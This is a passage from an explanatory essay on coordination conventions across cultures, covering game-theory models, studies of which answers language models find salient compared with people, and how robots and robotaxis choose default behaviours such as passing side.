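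However, payoffs don't always guide people to the best outcome. In the stag hunt with tokens, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if a player is at least 57% confident that her partner will hunt it too. With the numbers above, a player with an impulse to hunt the stag would be 82% confident in a partner from her own culture and only 50% confident in a foreigner, so she would hunt the stag with the first and a hare with the second. Kets and Sandroni warn that diverse societies may fall into a trap of low trust. Diversity helps people choose an option that is safe enough to try when they are unsure of each other, but that option may not be the best one.

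The number of people needed also matters. Kets and Sandroni consider people who want to overthrow a government but will succeed only if enough of them act. In a diverse society, the idea of acting is more likely to occur to at least one group but less likely to occur to every group at once. Diversity therefore makes a government more vulnerable if relatively few people can overthrow it, and safer if it takes many.

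The experiments support parts of this theory. It fits Jackson and Xing's finding that people predict their own population better. But the American students in the 2024 stag hunt took more risks with Chinese partners, whom they should have found harder to predict. In the Indian villages, high-caste pairs failed to establish cooperation even though the partners shared a culture. To explain these results, the theory would need to include what people believe about particular foreigners and how they react to a loss.

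In the parcels example, every match is worth the same, so no one can use the payoffs to find a better option. On this theory, mixing the two populations there does harm and brings no benefit.

### When one side won't change

In Kets and Sandroni's model, people can choose any option, whatever their culture. In *Coordination and Culture*, Carvalho (2010) examines what happens when culture rules some options out. For example, vegetarians won't eat meat to make a shared dinner easier, and Orthodox Jews won't work on the Sabbath to suit a colleague.

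He imagines two friends who want to meet at a bar, a café or a church. One is an atheist who refuses to go to church, and the other is a teetotaller who refuses to go to a bar. Each gets a payoff of 1 from meeting, plus something that depends on how much he likes the place. Suppose the atheist values the bar at 0.8 and the café at 0.1, while the teetotaller values the church at 0.8 and the café at 0.1. Their remaining choices are:

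| | Teetotaller goes to the café | Teetotaller goes to church |
|---|---|---|
| **Atheist goes to the bar** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| **Atheist goes to the café** | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.1, 0.8 |

They can meet only at the café, and both would be better off if they did. But if the atheist expects his friend to go to church, he would rather be at the bar than alone in the café. The teetotaller likewise prefers the church if he expects his friend to go to the bar. Staying apart is therefore also an equilibrium. Each prefers his favourite place to the café by 0.7, so he will go to the café only if he is at least 70% sure that the other will be there.

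Carvalho extends this to many players who meet repeatedly, adjust to what others have done and occasionally experiment. Groups with different restrictions can learn to coordinate, but with some combinations of preferences they fail permanently. Two groups with no permitted option in common can't coordinate at all.

A restriction can also benefit the people who keep to it. Suppose the teetotaller's friend is willing to go anywhere but likes the bar best. If the teetotaller were equally flexible, they might end up at the bar. But the friend knows the teetotaller will never go there, and so has to choose the café or the church to have company. Once a group has a reputation for refusing certain options, outsiders who want to coordinate with its members have to conform. Schelling had argued that people can gain from limiting their own choices in this way, and Carvalho applies the idea to whole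 cultures.

He also considers what happens if people can switch to another culture. In a society that starts with three cultures, at most two survive in the long run, one restrictive and one that permits everything. Members of these two always coordinate, because the permissive group can go along with whatever the restrictive group does.

In Carvalho's model, inflexibility helps determine who adapts. Suppose a worker from A has an injured shoulder and can lift only the left-hand parcel. A worker from B who knows this will reach left too, and the two will match every time. If the worker from B can lift only the right-hand parcel, they will never match, however well they understand each other.

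The flexible worker loses nothing by giving way, because neither worker cares which parcel goes first. But if the friend who likes the bar always gives way, he or she spends every evening somewhere else. Always having the flexible side adapt may therefore be fair when the parcels are identical but unfair when people have real preferences, even if it produces just as many matches.

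## Whose defaults AI systems already have

Most artificial agents learn from examples or practice, and they pick up tendencies that their designers never chose. Even a new robot may therefore have defaults that clash with people's.

### Defaults from text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. If "heads or tails" is much more common in that text than "tails or heads", the model will probably tend to put heads first too. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), this stage both creates and sharpens models' habits in choosing numbers. Some defaults may therefore come from whoever prepared the examples.

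Models' defaults are often stronger than people's. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name a city, a colour, a positive number and nine other things. When they only had to give an answer, two people agreed 14% of the time, and two runs of the same model agreed 58% of the time. When they had to match a partner of the same kind, agreement rose to 31% for people and 72% for models. Two different models trying to match agreed 53% of the time.

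Models also distinguish between a number that comes to mind and one that is easy to agree on. They answered 1 in 5.8% of cases when the task was just to pick a number, but in 78.8% when the task was to match. The number 1 was also the most common answer when Schelling asked people to match on a positive number.

### Defaults from recordings and practice

Some agents learn by imitating recorded play, often by crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Suppose the parcel robot learns from recordings of workers, 90% of whom come from population A and 10% from population B. In the recordings, 75% of reaches go left (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). A robot that copies this proportion will match a partner from A with probability 0.65 and a partner from B with probability 0.40. Its designers favoured A, perhaps without meaning to, by recruiting where most of the workers came from A.

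Recruitment rules can narrow the group further. Ballestero and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and accepted only people in the United States who were fluent in English and had an approval rating of at least 98%. They wanted a uniform group because culture may affect coordination. That makes sense for an experiment, but an agent trained on these people's choices would learn the defaults of fluent English speakers in the United States who have strong records in online studies.

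An agent can also learn without any human data, by practising with copies of itself. Suppose two copies of the robot's program start by reaching left half the time, and a few lucky matches on the left raise this to 55%. They now both reach left about 30% of the time (0.55²) and both reach right about 20% of the time (0.45²), so about 60% of their matches are on the left. If the program then reaches left 60% of the time and keeps updating this way, the proportion rises to 69%, 83% and then 96%.

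If the first lucky matches had been on the right, the program would have learned to reach right instead. Either version succeeds almost every time with copies of itself, so the designers can't tell from the practice scores which one they have. But among people from the two populations, 65% of whom reach left, the left-hand version would match about 65% of the time and the right-hand version about 35%.

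### The Nottingham and Amsterdam questions

To see whether language models find the same things salient as people, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models a set of questions that researchers had already put to people in two cities. The human answers come from Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*. About 50 people in Nottingham and about 50 in Amsterdam each faced 14 multiple-choice questions, under one of three instructions:

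- Pick: choose any option.
- Guess: predict what a partner would choose.
- Coordinate: choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

Aharon and colleagues scored the answers with the normalised coordination index. If n players choose among k options, and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

index = k × Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The sum divided by n(n − 1) is the match rate within the group, with a small correction because people can't be paired with themselves. Multiplying this rate by k gives an index of about 1 when people choose at random and exactly k when they all agree. If 40 of 50 people choose one of five options and the other 10 all choose a second option, the match rate is 0.67 and the index is 3.37.

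Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. The main analysis covers seven models that anyone can download and run: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss. The table gives average scores for people and for two of these three model families. The columns marked "local" give scores with prompts saying that the model was in Nottingham or Amsterdam.

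| | People | Llama, plain prompt | Llama, local prompt | Qwen, plain prompt | Qwen, local prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
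| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

People who were just picking agreed little more often than chance. In Nottingham, most of the improvement came when they had to guess, which suggests they could forecast each other's choices. In Amsterdam, guessing helped little but trying to coordinate helped a lot, as if people looked for a rule that both partners could follow. Bardsley and colleagues likewise found that one of their experiments supported a theory based on forecasts and the other supported a theory in which players reason as a team.

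The models' scores with the plain prompt changed much less between instructions. Much of their agreement was already there when they had no reason to agree.

People in the two cities answered different questions, so the two halves of the table can't be used to compare Dutch and English culture. The people in Nottingham scored higher when coordinating, but their questions may have had more obvious answers.

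Aharon and colleagues also pooled the answers of all seven models. People clearly outscored this pool on the Nottingham questions when guessing or coordinating with the plain prompt. Models within a family often agree on an answer that differs from other families' answers. If every Llama model chose one of five options and every Qwen model chose another, each family would score 5, but an equal mixture of the two would score only about 2.5.

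### Florida and Ontario

The index measures how concentrated the answers are, so groups that choose different answers can get similar scores. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. With the plain prompt, the models tended to choose whichever option came first in the list. When Aharon and colleagues used a prompt that recommended choosing something entirely different from the other options, the models mostly switched to Ontario, the only one in Canada, and scored 2.86.

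By this measure the models did almost exactly as well as people, but a person and a model would seldom have matched. A score of 2.88 with five options means that between 70% and 75% of people, and of models, chose their group's favourite, depending on how the rest divided. If the remaining choices were spread evenly in both groups, a person and a model would match about 11% of the time, compared with 20% if both chose at random.

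Another question asked people to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The prompt recommending something different raised the models' score to 3.25, but they then most often chose to win nothing. That is a sensible choice for a player looking for the odd one out, but it won't match a partner who chooses money.

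For an agent that works with people, the relevant figure is the match rate between a person and a model. Aharon and colleagues came close to measuring this. They mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B and calculated how much the index changed. On the Nottingham questions, under the instruction to coordinate, the mixture scored 0.87 lower than people alone with the plain prompt.

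We can use this drop to estimate how often a person and the model would match, if the mixture was half people and half model. Two answers drawn from it would both be human a quarter of the time, both be the model's a quarter of the time, and be one of each half the time. So

index of the mixture = ¼ × people's index + ¼ × model's index + ½ × person–model index

People scored 2.18, so the mixture scored about 1.31. The model's own index can't be much below 1, which means the person–model index was at most about 1.03, hardly better than chance. If the model agreed with itself as much as people agreed with each other, the figure would be only 0.44. The same calculation for all four prompts gives:

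| Prompt | Change when mixing | Person–model index, at most | Person–model index if the model scores 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Choose something entirely different | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Look for a unique, extreme or central option | −0.66 | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| Local | −0.49 | 1.79 | 1.20 |

These estimates are rough because each sample contained only 50 answers, but they suggest that a person and this model would have matched less often than chance with the prompt that produced Ontario. The local prompt did best, although its upper limit is still below the 2.18 that people achieved with each other. In Amsterdam, mixing also lowered the score with every prompt except the one recommending something different, where the score was almost unchanged.

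Aharon and colleagues point out that players who find different options salient may have no unique focal point in common. Their grouping of the answers suggests how this happened in Nottingham, where GPT-oss-120B concentrated on options that were central in some sense, such as the middle value in a range, while people used a wider variety of cues.

### What the local prompt changed

On some questions, the models' answers were closer to people's when the prompt told the models where they were. Asked to choose one of five times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models divided mostly between two options with the plain prompt, but with the local prompt they chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of a possible 5.

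On other questions, the local prompt seems to have led models to choose answers associated with Nottingham that local people would not expect each other to choose. When people had to guess a partner's choice among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most chose 2000. With the plain prompt, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. With the local prompt, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

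The local prompt also raised the models' scores when they were only picking, which made them less like people. In Amsterdam, Qwen's score for picking rose from 1.77 to 2.98, while people scored 1.12. A person from Amsterdam who is free to choose may want any of the options, but the models kept choosing the one they treated as typical.

It is hard to tell how much of the change the city caused. In the plain coordination prompt, the partner was another language model. In the local prompt, the partner was a human from Nottingham, and the model was asked for something both would like to do or have. A model might choose Saturday night because it sounds enjoyable, without using any knowledge of Nottingham.

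The mention of a human partner is probably not the main reason. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they faced "another person" instead of another model changed the agreement between copies by less than one percentage point, which was not significant. But this test would miss a change if all the copies switched together from one answer to another. A prompt that put the model in, say, Nairobi would help to separate the effects. If it raised the scores on the Nottingham questions just as much, and on the same answers, the name of the city would not explain the increase.

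### More reasoning did not help

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and GPT-oss has low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons. Aharon and colleagues expected that more reasoning might improve coordination, because earlier research suggested it does for people. They found no clear improvement at higher settings, and scores sometimes fell.

GPT-oss-120B's written steps show one way that reasoning can fail. The model often argued at length and then took the first option in the list, sometimes because it expected another model to do the same. This would work if both players saw the list in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options. If each player's list is shuffled separately, taking the first option matches no more often than choosing at random.

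The index partly hides this problem because the options appeared in only three orders. Suppose a model always chose the first of five options, and a different option came first in each order. It would give three answers 30 times each and score 1.63, whatever the options were. A score somewhat above 1 is therefore weak evidence that anything about the options themselves is salient to a model.

More reasoning also made no consistent difference in a bargaining game from earlier work by Mizrahi and colleagues. In the game, two players assign disks on a nine-by-nine board. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues combined GPT-oss-120B's choices with choices 93 university students had already made.

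Here students did better with the model than with each other, earning about 61 points over the ten boards compared with an average of 51.5. The model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. Students often used closeness too, and this shared rule depends on the board rather than on knowledge of a particular city. The smaller GPT-oss-20B did much worse, so scale helped in this game even though extra reasoning didn't.

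### Does the language of the prompt matter?

If defaults come from text, a model might have different ones in different languages. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested this by asking models in several languages for a random number within a range such as one to ten. Some models gave systematically less varied answers in some languages than in others.

This shows that language affects the spread of answers, but not that a model's most common answer differs between languages. A model could answer seven 60% of the time in one language and 90% in another, and its default would still be seven in both. To find a difference that matters for coordination, we'd need to compare the most common answer in each language.

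A model may also work out its answer in a different language from the user's prompt. Coronado-Blázquez found that one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote its intermediate steps in the language of the prompt if that was Chinese, English or Spanish, but mostly in English if it was any other language. He takes this as a sign that those three languages made up most of the model's training text, although later training could also have taught it to switch to English.

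Language is also a poor guide to country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses Arabic to compare models with people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English to compare them with people in Britain, Kenya and the United States. As with calendars, a model given only the language has to assume the country.

### Whose survey answers models resemble

Researchers have tested AI models for cultural bias more often with opinions than with coordination games. They usually compare models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as religion, politics and social norms. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the survey's latest wave covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. A person's opinion about marriage doesn't predict what she will choose in a coordination game,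 but if a model's opinions come mainly from one part of the world, its other defaults may well come from there too.

Tao and colleagues studied this kind of bias in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) and tried to reduce it by naming a country in the prompt. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) suggests that this helps but doesn't remove the bias. It places models on a map that groups countries by their survey answers. When the prompt asked for the answers of a "typical person", the models were among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved them closer to it, but they consistently fell short of its position.

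The models' answers were also much more alike than those of real people in the same country. This matters if designers use a model to simulate the people their robot will work with. Suppose 80% of a population reach left, but simulated people do so 98% of the time. The simulation would predict that two people chosen at random match 96% of the time, when the real figure is 68%.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on ten personal dilemmas in ten countries. Compared with people's survey answers, the models leaned significantly towards individualism, which roughly means putting your own wishes ahead of your family's or group's. The gap was largest for Nigeria. It was about the same for Claude and GPT-5.4, and smaller for Gemini.

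Japan was the only country where the models leaned the other way. The paper attributes this to the models following a traditional stereotype of Japan instead of what Japanese people now say in surveys. Naming a country can therefore shift a model too far as well as not far enough, and a robot that adapts to a Japanese partner in this way may be adapting to the stereotype instead of the person.

All three models responded strongly when the prompt named a country, but the prompt's language affected each one differently. When the prompt was in the country's own language, Claude's answers became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. A bilingual user who switches languages mid-conversation could therefore get different defaults, and the direction of the shift would depend on which company's model she uses.

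## Following one population's defaults

Designers can choose a robot's habits deliberately instead of letting it pick them up by accident. The simplest way is to give the robot one default to use with everyone. Designers then have to decide what that default should be and whose habits should count in choosing it.

### The best single choice

Suppose population k supplies a share wₖ of the robot's partners, and its members choose option a with probability pₖ(a). If the robot always chooses a, then adding up over the populations gives

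match rate for a = Σ wₖ pₖ(a)

The best single choice is the option with the highest total. In the parcels example, reaching left gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65, and reaching right gives 0.35. The robot should therefore always reach left, which will match 80% of its partners from A and 30% of those from B.

Making the robot reach left 65% of the time, like a typical worker, lowers the match rate to 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.545, because the robot then makes 35% of its reaches on the side that only 35% of partners choose. Any other mixture of left and right also matches less than 65% of the time, because its match rate is a weighted average of 0.65 and 0.35.

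| What the robot does | Partners from A | Partners from B | All partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches left | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Copies the workers (left 65% of the time) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.545 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always reaches right | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The designers can find the best choice with a rough estimate of B's share of the partners. If that share is w, reaching left matches 0.8 − 0.5w of the partners, which is more than half whenever w is below 60%. An estimate of 30% could be badly wrong without changing the answer. The designers should count lifts rather than people, though. If workers from B make up 30% of the staff but do 65% of the heavy lifting, the robot should reach right.

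### Equal match rates

If the robot always reaches left, lifts fail 70% of the time with partners from B and 20% with partners from A. Designers who find this unfair might try to give both populations the same match rate. If the robot reaches left with probability r, it matches partners from A with probability 0.2 + 0.6r and partners from B with probability 0.7 − 0.4r. These are equal only when r is 0.5, so the robot has to choose left or right at random with equal probability, which gives both populations a match rate of 50%.

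In 100 lifts, 70 with partners from A and 30 from B, tossing the coin results in six more successful lifts for B and 21 fewer for A. Someone who thinks the failures fall too heavily on B might accept that exchange. Equal rates are much harder to defend if the populations lean the same way. Suppose 56% of B reached left, as the evidence on reading direction suggested they might. Always reaching left would then match 80% of A and 56% of B, but equal rates would still require a coin and bring both down to 50%, which philosophers call levelling down. Designers can avoid this by maximising the match rate of whichever population does worst, which means tossing a coin in the original example and always reaching left in this one.

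The coin also prevents people who work with the robot repeatedly from learning to match it. If the robot always reaches left, a worker from B can notice this and do the same every time. A fixed default that starts out unfair may therefore serve B better in the end, although B's workers have to do most of the adjusting. If each worker has a firm habit, out of every 100 partners, 21 from B and 14 from A would have to change sides.

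### Which population to follow

In a one-shot interaction, the people present have a strong claim to set the default because only they can succeed or fail. If 80% of the night shift comes from B, the robot would match 60% of its night partners by reaching right and 40% by reaching left. But if it followed each shift's default, it would change sides between shifts, which would confuse anyone who worked both. The company would also have to keep records of who worked each shift and where they came from.

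The local majority changes more slowly, so newcomers have only one habit to learn. However, it isn't clear how large an area "local" should cover. Suppose a company owns the two warehouses from the earlier example, one with 70% of its workers from A and the other with 70% from B. If the warehouses are equally busy, the best single default is left, which gives match rates of 65% and 45%, or 55% on average. With a separate default for each warehouse, the rates are 65% and 55%, or 60% on average. The company might still prefer a single default if its workers often move between sites. Under either arrangement, the default can go against a minority's habit for as long as they work there.

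A local convention can override the majority's habit. If British tourists outnumbered the French on a road in Normandy, everyone should still keep right, because everyone expects it. But a place may have no convention for a given choice. Nobody in a new warehouse expects the others to reach left, so designers who called the majority's habit "the local custom" would give it authority it doesn't have.

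People in the same profession can share defaults across countries. When two motor vessels meet head-on at sea, international rules require both to turn to starboard, so a British captain and a French one pass safely even though they drive on different sides of the road at home. Training strengthens these defaults, and people in the profession expect each other to follow them. But a robot in a hospital also meets patients and visitors, who haven't had the staff's training.

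Designers could also give priority to the worst-served group, especially if failures harm that group more. Suppose a failed lift did four times as much harm to a partner from B as to one from A. Always reaching right would then do slightly less harm overall than always reaching left, even though it would fail more often. Deciding which groups to compare is difficult, because workers also differ by age, handedness and shift, and each way of dividing them may show a different group doing worst. Always reaching right would also make A the worst-served population, with a match rate of 20%.

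### Where the place decides

A self-driving taxi in Tokyo should keep left even if its maker and its passenger are both American, because it has to coordinate with other road users. The passenger should also get in on the car's left, where the pavement normally is in Tokyo, although an American might wait on the right.

A country is sometimes too large to have a single default. An app that told visitors to Japan to stand on the same side of the escalator everywhere would be wrong in either Tokyo or Osaka. People using the same web form may not share a location at all. An American and a Briton who exchange dates through a website can't look around to see whether the day or the month comes first.

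The American company Waymo built its taxi service in cities where people drive on the right. According to The Robot Report, its testing in Tokyo began with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu driving its cars manually through seven central wards to help engineers adapt the system to local traffic patterns and road features. Waymo said that by March 2026 the cars were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu's crew behind the wheel. A Greek news report, Flash's *Τα ταξί-ρομπότ έφτασαν στην Ευρώπη*, describes a similar sequence in London. Waymo collected tens of thousands of miles of data, used them to train its system in simulation, and then let the cars drive themselves with a safety driver on board.

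Engineers already know which side of the road a country drives on, so they need local driving data mainly to capture unwritten habits. If the software learns these habits from taxi drivers, it may pick up the defaults of their profession as well as those of the place. Tokyo's taxi drivers, for example, may pull out, wait or give way differently from other drivers in the city.

The British company Wayve relies less on local preparation. Its system learns from experience, without traditional high-precision maps of the area, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*. The article describes a Wayve car in Whitehall that mistook a parked vehicle for the back of a traffic queue and stopped behind it, so the safety driver had to steer round it. Knowing that Britons drive on the left would not have helped the car tell the difference.

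Wayve and Uber opened London's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026, but with a human in the driver's seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a driver, and that the service didn't use Britain's permit route for driverless taxis, which opened in May. In October, CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) reported that Waymo still aimed to open in London before the end of the year. In November, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reported that Waymo was still running trials and planned to admit the public the following year.

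Waymo's Tokyo service has also not started. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* announces an agreement with Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO to prepare an unmanned service for 2027. But The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* (2026) reports that in September Japan still required a human in the driver's seat and Waymo still needed permits.

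Toyota will install Waymo's system in its bZ4X electric cars for driverless taxis in Japan. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) notes that Toyota also plans to sell these cars in Britain, where drivers sit on the right, as in Japan. The same car suits both countries' roads, but its software will still have to handle differences in how people drive.

Even a default that suits a place needs exceptions. Roadworks, for example, can suspend the usual arrangement for a night, and human drivers expect each other to notice. LBC reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone.

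### Robots that pass on a chosen side

Pedestrians have weaker side preferences than drivers, and usually no law sets which side they must use, so designers have to choose one themselves. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to build the choice into a robot. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. They rewarded simulated agents for reaching their goals, penalized them for colliding, and had each one plan as if the others followed the same strategy.

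These agents developed a side preference without any instruction. In one symmetric test they passed each other on the right, but when the two agents differed in size and speed, they passed on the left. Chen and colleagues couldn't control the preference, which depended largely on the network's starting values and on the random situations in training. To control it, they added a second term to the reward:

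total reward = reward for reaching the goal without collisions + side penalty

Chen and colleagues taught agents to pass on the right by giving an agent a side penalty whenever another agent was in the wrong zone. For oncoming agents, this zone ran from one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to the right. An agent could avoid the penalty by moving right, which put the other agent on its left. Similar zones covered overtaking and crossing paths. If the designers reversed the zones, agents learned to keep left instead.

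The penalty says nothing about when to turn or how sharply. It can be crude because the two sides are otherwise equally good, so a small bias is enough to break the tie. In 200 random tests with two agents, the results for passing were:

| Training | Left-handed passing | Right-handed passing | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 10% | 90% | 0.27 seconds |
| Penalty for left-handed rules | 98% | 2% | 0.30 seconds |
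| Penalty for right-handed rules | 2% | 98% | 0.31 seconds |

The extra time is the delay compared with walking straight to the goal at the preferred speed. An earlier version of the program without the penalty averaged 0.25 seconds of extra time, so following a side rule added about 0.05 seconds, or 20%.

Chen and colleagues then put the right-handed version in a real vehicle, because people in North America keep right. It made ten indoor trips at walking pace among students and tourists. On average, about ten people a minute came within two metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The trips showed that the robot could move safely through a crowd, but not how much keeping right helped, because they didn't send a left-handed robot through the same building.

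The formula for the best single choice gives a rough estimate of the benefit. A robot that always went right would match about 69% of the walkers in the circle experiments on the first move, while two of those walkers choosing independently would match 57% of the time.

Later researchers have kept the basic method. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) uses a penalty region that is one and a half times as wide on an agent's right as on its left, so that agents learn to prefer passing on the right. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists penalties for violating social norms as one way to design rewards. With this method, designers choose the norm before training, so a robot moved from Boston to a city where people keep left may need a different version of its program.

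### Norms from a crossing game

In July 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing and elsewhere described a way to extract norms from people's behaviour instead of writing them in by hand. Their paper, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, used a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, both heading for the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses points for changing speed, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 points and the car with −100. Unlike the workers reaching for parcels, these players succeed by doing different things, and each would rather go first.

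Ninety-six adults played 3,456 games against each other. Yang and colleagues compared games that went well with games that went badly and found three differences:

- Outcome predictability: in good games, it was clear early on who would cross first.
- Value alignment: one player pressed on and the other gave way.
- Advantage awareness: the player who was closer or faster tended to go first, and the car had some extra priority.

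They measured predictability with entropy. If a program trained on these games gives the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, car first or collision) probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. In good games it fell quickly.

Yang and colleagues wrote the principles into instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small program to copy its decisions. When 24 new people played with this program, each pair's combined score was on average 43% higher than that of pairs of people in the original games, and nearly four times as high as with an agent whose instructions only described the task. The people's own scores averaged 68 points, higher than with any other agent in the test.

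Much of this gain probably came from avoiding collisions. An agent told only to fear collisions did almost as well, and the combined score with the three principles was just 12% higher.

It is less clear whose norms the agent learned. Yang and colleagues describe their participants by age and gender, but not by home region or driving experience. They found no significant effect of age or gender on people's scores, although the result for age was borderline (p = 0.051). Even equal scores wouldn't show that two groups have the same habits, because one group could score well by letting cars go first and another by letting pedestrians go first, and they would still collide with each other.

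People played in fixed groups of three, and scores differed widely between groups. In one group, the three men averaged between 15 and 18 points against each other, while in another the averages were between 60 and 71. A single reckless player could have lowered the first group's scores, or the groups may have settled into different ways of playing.

Some of the principles may work in other places. For example, knowing early who will go first helps whatever the local custom is. The car's extra priority seems less likely to work elsewhere, because it partly reflects the researchers' decision to penalize the car less for collisions. In a city where pedestrians expect cars to wait, an agent with this habit might keep driving just as a pedestrian steps out. Researchers would need to have the agent play with people from such a city to find out whether its norms are general or local.

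### Averages, discrimination and change

A match rate of 65% can mean that everyone succeeds in about 65% of lifts, or that 65% of people always succeed and the rest never do. The population average is the same in both cases. If people have firm habits, a robot that always reaches left will always fail with 35 of every 100 partners, and 14 of those 35 come from A, even though left is A's default.

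A defender of the fixed default can reply that the robot treats all its partners alike, so it can't misjudge someone by her name or the script she reads, and that people who reach the wrong way can learn what it does. This is a good answer for people who work with the robot every day, but it doesn't help someone who works with it only once.

A default can also be discriminatory. If most people in a place expect women to give way to men, an agent that maximised its match rate would expect it too. The formula doesn't suit such cases because it assumes that nobody cares which option is chosen.

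A default that looks harmless can also cause trouble. Suppose a supervisor ranks workers by how many lifts they complete with the robot. Workers from B fail three and a half times as often as workers from A, so they will look less competent. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can count as indirect discrimination if it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it. Even if the default makes the warehouse more efficient, that doesn't justify using the failed lifts to rank people.

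If B's share of the lifts later rose from 30% to 65%, the formula would favour reaching right, by 52.5% to 47.5%. But by then most workers may have learned to reach left with this robot. If 90% of them have, switching the robot to the right would cut the match rate from 90% to 10% until they noticed. The designers should therefore look at what people do with the robot now, not at what they would do at home, although this means a default can outlast the majority that justified it. If the designers decide to switch, they should tell everyone in advance, as the Swedish government did.

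### Pulling minorities towards the majority

An agent that many people use can also change the habits it was built to follow. Consider the second warehouse, where 45% of reaches go left at first and workers copy the majority as in the earlier model. Now suppose the company brings in robots that always reach left, and that they make up 20% of the reaches workers see:

| Round | Workers reaching left, no robots | Workers reaching left, with robots |
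|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 42% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 78% |
| 3 | 28% | 91% |
| 4 | 17% | 95% |

The robots lead the workers to settle on the left, although most of them preferred the right and would have settled there without the robots. Even robots that made up only 5% of the reaches would have the same effect, though more slowly, because the workers start so close to an even split.

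Copies of one program often all push toward the same default, which human newcomers would seldom do. Ballestero and colleagues found that runs of the same language model agreed far more often than people did. A company that sold the same robot to hundreds of warehouses could therefore spread A's default to places where few people from A work.

For the parcels, this might not matter once everyone has changed, but during the change it can make people from B worse at coordinating with each other. At first 30% of them reach left, and two of them match with probability 0.58. As more pick up the robot's habit, that probability falls to 0.50 when half reach left, and returns to 0.58 only when 70% do. People may also value some defaults for their own sake, such as how they greet each other or which day begins their week, and would lose something if these changed, even if coordination improved.

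The cheek-kissing data from France suggest that people give way to a local majority, but that majority was human. Yang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether an agent has the same effect, because each participant met four kinds of agent within about half an hour. A better test would compare how people coordinate with each other before and after several months of using one agent, and include similar people who hadn't used it.

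Designers can limit the pull by setting the default separately for each place. In the first warehouse, the workers would have settled on the left without any robots, so robots that reach left only make this happen sooner. Robots that reach right would do the same in the second warehouse, where the workers would have settled on the right. The minority in each warehouse would still change its habits, but to match its colleagues rather than a majority somewhere else.

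## Adapting to each partner

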